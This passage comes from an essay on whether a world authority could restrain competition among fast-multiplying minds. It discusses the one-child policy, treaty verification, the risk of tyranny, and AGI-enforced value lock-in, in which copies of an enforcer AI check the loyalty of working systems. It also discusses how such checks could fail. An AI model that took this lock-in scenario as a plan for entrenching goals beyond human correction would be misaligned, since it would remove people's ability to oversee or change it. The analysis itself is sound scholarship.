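Greater wealth might help prevent a takeover. Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel's argument that rich people have less reason to fight because they gain less from each extra dollar. But this depends on human psychology, and selection could favour agents that always want more.

New technology might also reduce the need for trust. Reliable lie detectors could reveal how determined a leader is, and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. States could pay large deposits into escrow that they would lose if they broke a treaty. A deposit works only if it is worth more than the gains from cheating, which is difficult to ensure when those gains compound. A power that secretly grew one percentage point faster than agreed would gain about 10% on its rivals in ten years, but 148-fold in 500,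 so inspectors would have to catch the cheating early.

Rivals might even build "treaty bots" together, machines that would enforce an agreement without taking further orders from either side. Both sides would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the design. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants for software to check whether objects presented for dismantling were nuclear weapons. The code had to look honest to expert judges but secretly approve fakes. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object containing very little fissile material passed as a weapon.

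Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing one another their code and rewriting themselves to keep their promises. Assadi doubts this. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand and control their own workings little better than we do our brains, so showing their code might not prove much.

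## What would control cost, and could it last?

An authority strong enough to limit how fast everyone multiplies could also do great harm. China tried such control on about a fifth of humanity from 1980 to 2015, but nobody has tried it on the whole world.

### China's one-child policy

The policy limited most urban couples to one child. From the mid-1980s, many rural couples could have a second if the first was a girl, and most ethnic minorities could have two or more. Local officials' careers depended on meeting birth targets. Parents who had a child without permission could lose a government job or face a fine of several years' income. Officials commonly required women to have an IUD fitted after a first birth, and one partner to be sterilised after a second. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors carried out about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. As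 late as 2012, officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy because her family had not paid the fine.

Most of the fall in fertility came before the one-child policy. Chinese women had nearly six children on average in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979. But this decline wasn't purely voluntary, because an earlier campaign pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children.

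The Chinese government says its birth limits prevented 400 million births. *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) rejects this figure, which assumes that the trend from before 1970 would otherwise have continued, and attributes most of the fertility decline after 1980 to economic development. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) compared China with other countries and concluded that restrictions since 1971 had made the population 360 to 520 million smaller by 2015. The dispute is hard to settle because the estimate depends on which countries are used to show what would have happened in China without restrictions. Thailand's fertility fell from more than five births per woman to about two in twenty years without a legal limit, but Thailand was richer than China at the time.

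The policy was a weak defence against takeover, because a quota stops a takeover only if it binds the fastest multipliers. This one aimed to reduce the total number of births, and its exemptions let some groups grow faster than others. Ethnic minorities rose from 6.7% of the population in 1982 to 8.9% in 2020, although some of that rise came from people changing their registered ethnicity.

China was also slow to change course. Fertility fell below replacement in the early 1990s, but the government kept the one-child limit for more than twenty years after that. By the time it allowed three children, in 2021, women were having little more than one on average.

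### Tyranny, stagnation and uncorrected mistakes

In a chapter quoted by Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He lowers the estimate to 0.1% if the number of countries never falls, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one.

The reason is succession. The Soviet Union and China both became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because later leaders were less committed to the system. An earlier draft of the chapter, quoted by Econlib (2005), says that such regimes have to let future leaders learn from freer rivals in order to keep up, but what those leaders see abroad weakens their faith in the system. A totalitarian government with no rivals could keep its future leaders from seeing any alternative.

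The 80,000 Hours overview *Stable totalitarianism* argues that there is less reason to worry, because a tyranny would have to complete several unlikely steps, starting with gaining control of a large part of the world. But anyone who builds a singleton to restrain evolution will already have completed the first step.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, adds that people who become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. Dictators might not need secret police if they can design the minds of new citizens to approve of the regime.

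A well-meaning authority could still do damage by making every place alike. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* that industries with only a few firms innovate much less than those with many competing firms. He thinks strict, globally coordinated regulation has had a similar effect on nuclear power. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also points out that nobody can move away from a world government whose policies harm them.

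Suppose 100 countries each choose their own version of a new policy, and each version has a 10% chance of being disastrous. About ten countries will suffer, and the other 90 can see what happened and help. If a world government chooses one version for everyone, there is a 10% chance that all 100 suffer. The average number of victims is the same, but recovery is much harder when there is no healthy country left to help or to copy.

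Central control has better odds, however, when one failure is enough to ruin everyone. If each of 100 countries has a 1% chance of creating locusts that nobody can contain, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Carlsmith thinks this conflict between too much control and too little runs through much writing about the future. Preventing bad competitors from arising could mean limits on new kinds of minds, on growth and on settling space. Carlsmith compares this to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. People who call for more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, and may get a worse one. Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of constraint, at least on locusts.

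Bostrom hopes to soften the conflict with a minimal singleton, which would allow experiments and step in only if one turned dangerous. That works if the authority can still stop the experiment once it becomes dangerous. If minds copy themselves every day, it might have only weeks to act. Bostrom treats which policies to support today as a separate question, and warns that a singleton could increase the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent.

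### How bad would an uncontrolled future be?

Bostrom's worst case is a rich economy in which nobody feels anything, which he calls an "uninhabited society". Something like this is worth fearing because strong selection for one quality tends to separate it from others that used to accompany it. When growers selected tomatoes for yield and shelf life, for example, the tomatoes lost flavour. Joy and friendship would be safe only if they helped competitors win.

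Carlsmith thinks the result might not be quite so empty, for several reasons of unequal strength:

- **Consciousness** may come with any mind that can model itself and its surroundings. If so, competitors couldn't get rid of it without becoming less capable.
- **Pleasure** may be bound up with getting what one wants, and competitors would still want things. Carlsmith finds this harder to believe.
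- **Cooperation** helps competitors too, but it gives them no reason to be kind to anyone too weak to help or harm them.
- **Diversity** might survive because no single strategy beats all the others. The world could then look more like a changing ecosystem than endless copies of one machine.

Such a world would still have wars. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about it as they do about wild nature, which some admire and others find horrifying.

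Carlsmith leaves open whether the winners would feel anything. If they did, an uncontrolled future could be better than Bostrom fears, but it could also be considerably worse, because conscious competitors might suffer enormously, which couldn't happen in a universe without consciousness.

This affects how much risk of tyranny is worth accepting. On the following invented scale, a good future under control is worth 100 and an empty universe is worth 0. The example assumes that control either works well or becomes a permanent tyranny.

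| Value of the uncontrolled future | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny, if tyranny is worth 0 | If tyranny is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | any | 75% |
| 0 | any | 50% |
| 50 | 50% | 25% |
| 75 | 25% | 12.5% |

Someone who accepts Caplan's 25% and thinks a permanent tyranny would be as bad as a good future would be good would expect control to turn out worse than an uncontrolled future worth more than 50. The comparison is rough because Caplan's figure is for regimes that last at least a thousand years, not forever. The table also leaves out stagnation and the possibility that control fails.

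### Could AI make control permanent?

Rulers die, and their successors often have different goals, which has limited how long a ruler's goals can last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, would remove this limit. Institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

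In Forethought's summary, a dominant power would write a constitution and give an AGI the goal of enforcing it. All military and police machines would have to obey it. The power would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the power would reload the original AGI to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

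The constitution could leave room for change. Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the future "locked in" once uncertainty about how it will turn out drops sharply, even if society keeps changing afterwards.

To have an even chance of surviving for a million years, an institution must keep its average risk of failing in any one year to about one in 1.4 million. MacAskill argues that a government needn't be this secure at the start. If it is secure for ten years, it can use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

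Seventeen such stages would last about 1.3 million years. If each stage had a 10% chance of failure, the government would have only a 17% chance of surviving them all, even though its risk per year would halve with each stage. But if the first stage had a 10% risk and the total risk halved with each later stage, the government would have an 81% chance of lasting forever. So each stage has to carry less total risk than the one before, even though it is longer.

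In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that being immortal doesn't keep anyone's values stable. Cities, firms and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values change constantly. Software doesn't age either, yet large programs become harder to maintain. Programmers patch them to keep up with a changing world, and each patch entangles parts that used to be separate. Eventually someone throws the program away and starts again. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his own case that this may be the most important century in history.

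Hanson's objection shows where the backup plan could go wrong, though it doesn't refute the plan. A perfect copy of the original enforcer would be as loyal as ever, but it might not understand a world a thousand years more advanced. Its goals might shift if it learned enough to understand that world, and otherwise it would be checking the loyalty of systems it couldn't follow. MacAskill expects the problem to fade once there is nothing important left to invent. The danger would then be greatest before that point, when the enforcer would have to keep pace with rapid change and might have only a short track record.

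### Policing without rivals

In nature, competition between groups can remove those whose policing has decayed, but a lone world authority has no rivals.

Suppose policing breaks down in 2% of groups each century, and neighbours whose policing still works soon replace those groups. At any time, nearly all groups are well policed, and this can continue indefinitely. Nothing replaces a single authority after it fails, so with the same 2% risk each century, it has a 36% chance of still working after 5,000 years and a 13% chance after 10,000.

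One speaker in the forum dialogue *A Brief Chat on World Government* argues that an organisation without rivals declines until it is barely competent enough to survive, then collapses when two crises hit at once. States do seem to become more fragile with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) examined hundreds of premodern states and found that their risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries, then levelled off. But most of these states had neighbours ready to conquer them, so the study can't show how long a state would last without any. Another post, on Overcoming Bias, suggests that a world government could preserve itself more easily because it would have no rivals to conquer it, even if it was doing harm.

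If world governments decay, a bad one will not last forever, but a good one will also eventually lose control over fast multipliers. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he had overlooked the most worrying case, a world government that is competent and has bad values.

An authority without rivals could try to create a substitute for them. It might let regions run their own enforcement and give the territory of those that do it worst to those that do it best, or have independently built AI systems inspect one another. These measures would probably slow the decay. But inspectors look for the failures their designers expected, while competition between groups in nature exposes any weakness that leaves a group with fewer descendants, including weaknesses nobody has thought of. And if regions could really take territory from one another, selection would again favour those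 best at taking it.

### Meeting another civilisation

Even a perfectly stable authority might eventually meet an equal. Assadi, crediting Finnveden, notes that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. Hanson expects such a meeting in roughly a billion years, but Carlsmith thinks life is probably too rare for one to happen.

The resources a controlled civilisation would have when it met another depend on whether it had settled space. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that a world government will be tempted to ban interstellar settlement, because a single colony that escapes its rules could undo what the rules achieved. A civilisation that kept the ban for a billion years would have only a few planets when it met a neighbour with millions of galaxies.

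Delaying expansion would sacrifice far less territory than banning it. If a civilisation spent 10,000 years working out how to keep its colonies loyal, then expanded for the rest of the billion years at the same speed as its neighbour, its territory would be only about 0.003% smaller than if it had left at once. The two would meet as near equals. The civilisation would again have an outside competitor, so any resources it used for music would be unavailable for weapons. It could still use resources freely if defence took few of them or the neighbour would keep to a border. Otherwise it would face the choice Bostrom wanted a singleton to avoid, though perhaps after a billion good years.
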